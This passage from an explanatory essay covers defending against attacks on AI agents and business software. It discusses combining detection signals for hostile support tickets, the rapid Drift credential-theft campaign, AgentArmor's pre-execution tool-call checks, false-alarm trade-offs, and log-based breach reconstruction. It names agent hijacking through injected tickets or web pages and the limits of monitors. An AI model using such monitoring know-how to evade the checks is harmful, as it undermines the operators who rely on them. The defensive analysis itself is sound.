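*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining signals that work by different mechanisms, because an attacker then has to evade all of them. For hostile tickets, the shop could combine an unusual number of lookups with a mismatch between the sender and the customer in the record. Both signals would still appear together on the day of a product recall, so the shop would have to measure how often they coincide in its own sessions instead of multiplying their separate rates.

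### Stopping a theft or reconstructing it

A correct alert can still come too late. Foulger describes a second customer whose account logged in through Drift from the same rare address on 18 August 2025. The attacker queried support cases, started a bulk export job and sent a deletion request, all within one minute of the login. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer's settings required a person to confirm this. Few security teams could have read and approved the suggestion in a minute, and even the three-minute export at Cloudflare would have left little time.

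Software that blocks actions automatically can be fast enough to stop an attack. AgentArmor checks each tool call before it runs, and in tests with GPT-4o it reduced attack success from 28% to 4%. This is fair evidence that detection can prevent harm, but only for fixed attacks in simulated applications. The check added roughly 21 seconds, which hardly matters for an email reply but would annoy someone waiting in a live chat.

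Automatic blocking also turns every false alarm into an interruption. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the company with a million sessions would wrongly stop about 1,000, which it could pass to human staff, but at 2% it would stop 20,000. It makes more sense to block only actions that the agent almost never needs. The bicycle shop could hold any email containing more than one customer's address until someone approves it, and most customers would never notice.

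The evidence that logs help reconstruct an attack is stronger because it comes from real thefts. In the Drift campaign, the logs survived the attacker's deletions, so Cloudflare could rebuild most of what happened. Railway likewise used its database logs to see which variables an intruder had searched for. Each investigation helped the company work out what the intruder had wanted and which customers to warn.

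Investigating a known breach is also easier than monitoring all activity. A Drift customer who learned of the breach could search one account over a few weeks. If that account had 1,000 sessions and ten belonged to the attacker, the detector from the earlier example would give nine true alerts and about one false one. The proportion of true alerts is this high mainly because a notification from someone else narrowed the search.

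Published investigations probably make reconstruction look more reliable than it is, because companies without useful logs have little to publish. Cloudflare and Railway were also tracing the use of stolen credentials, which leaves records of logins and queries. When an attacker hijacks an agent through a hostile ticket or web page, investigators also need a stored copy of the text the agent read to reconstruct the attack.
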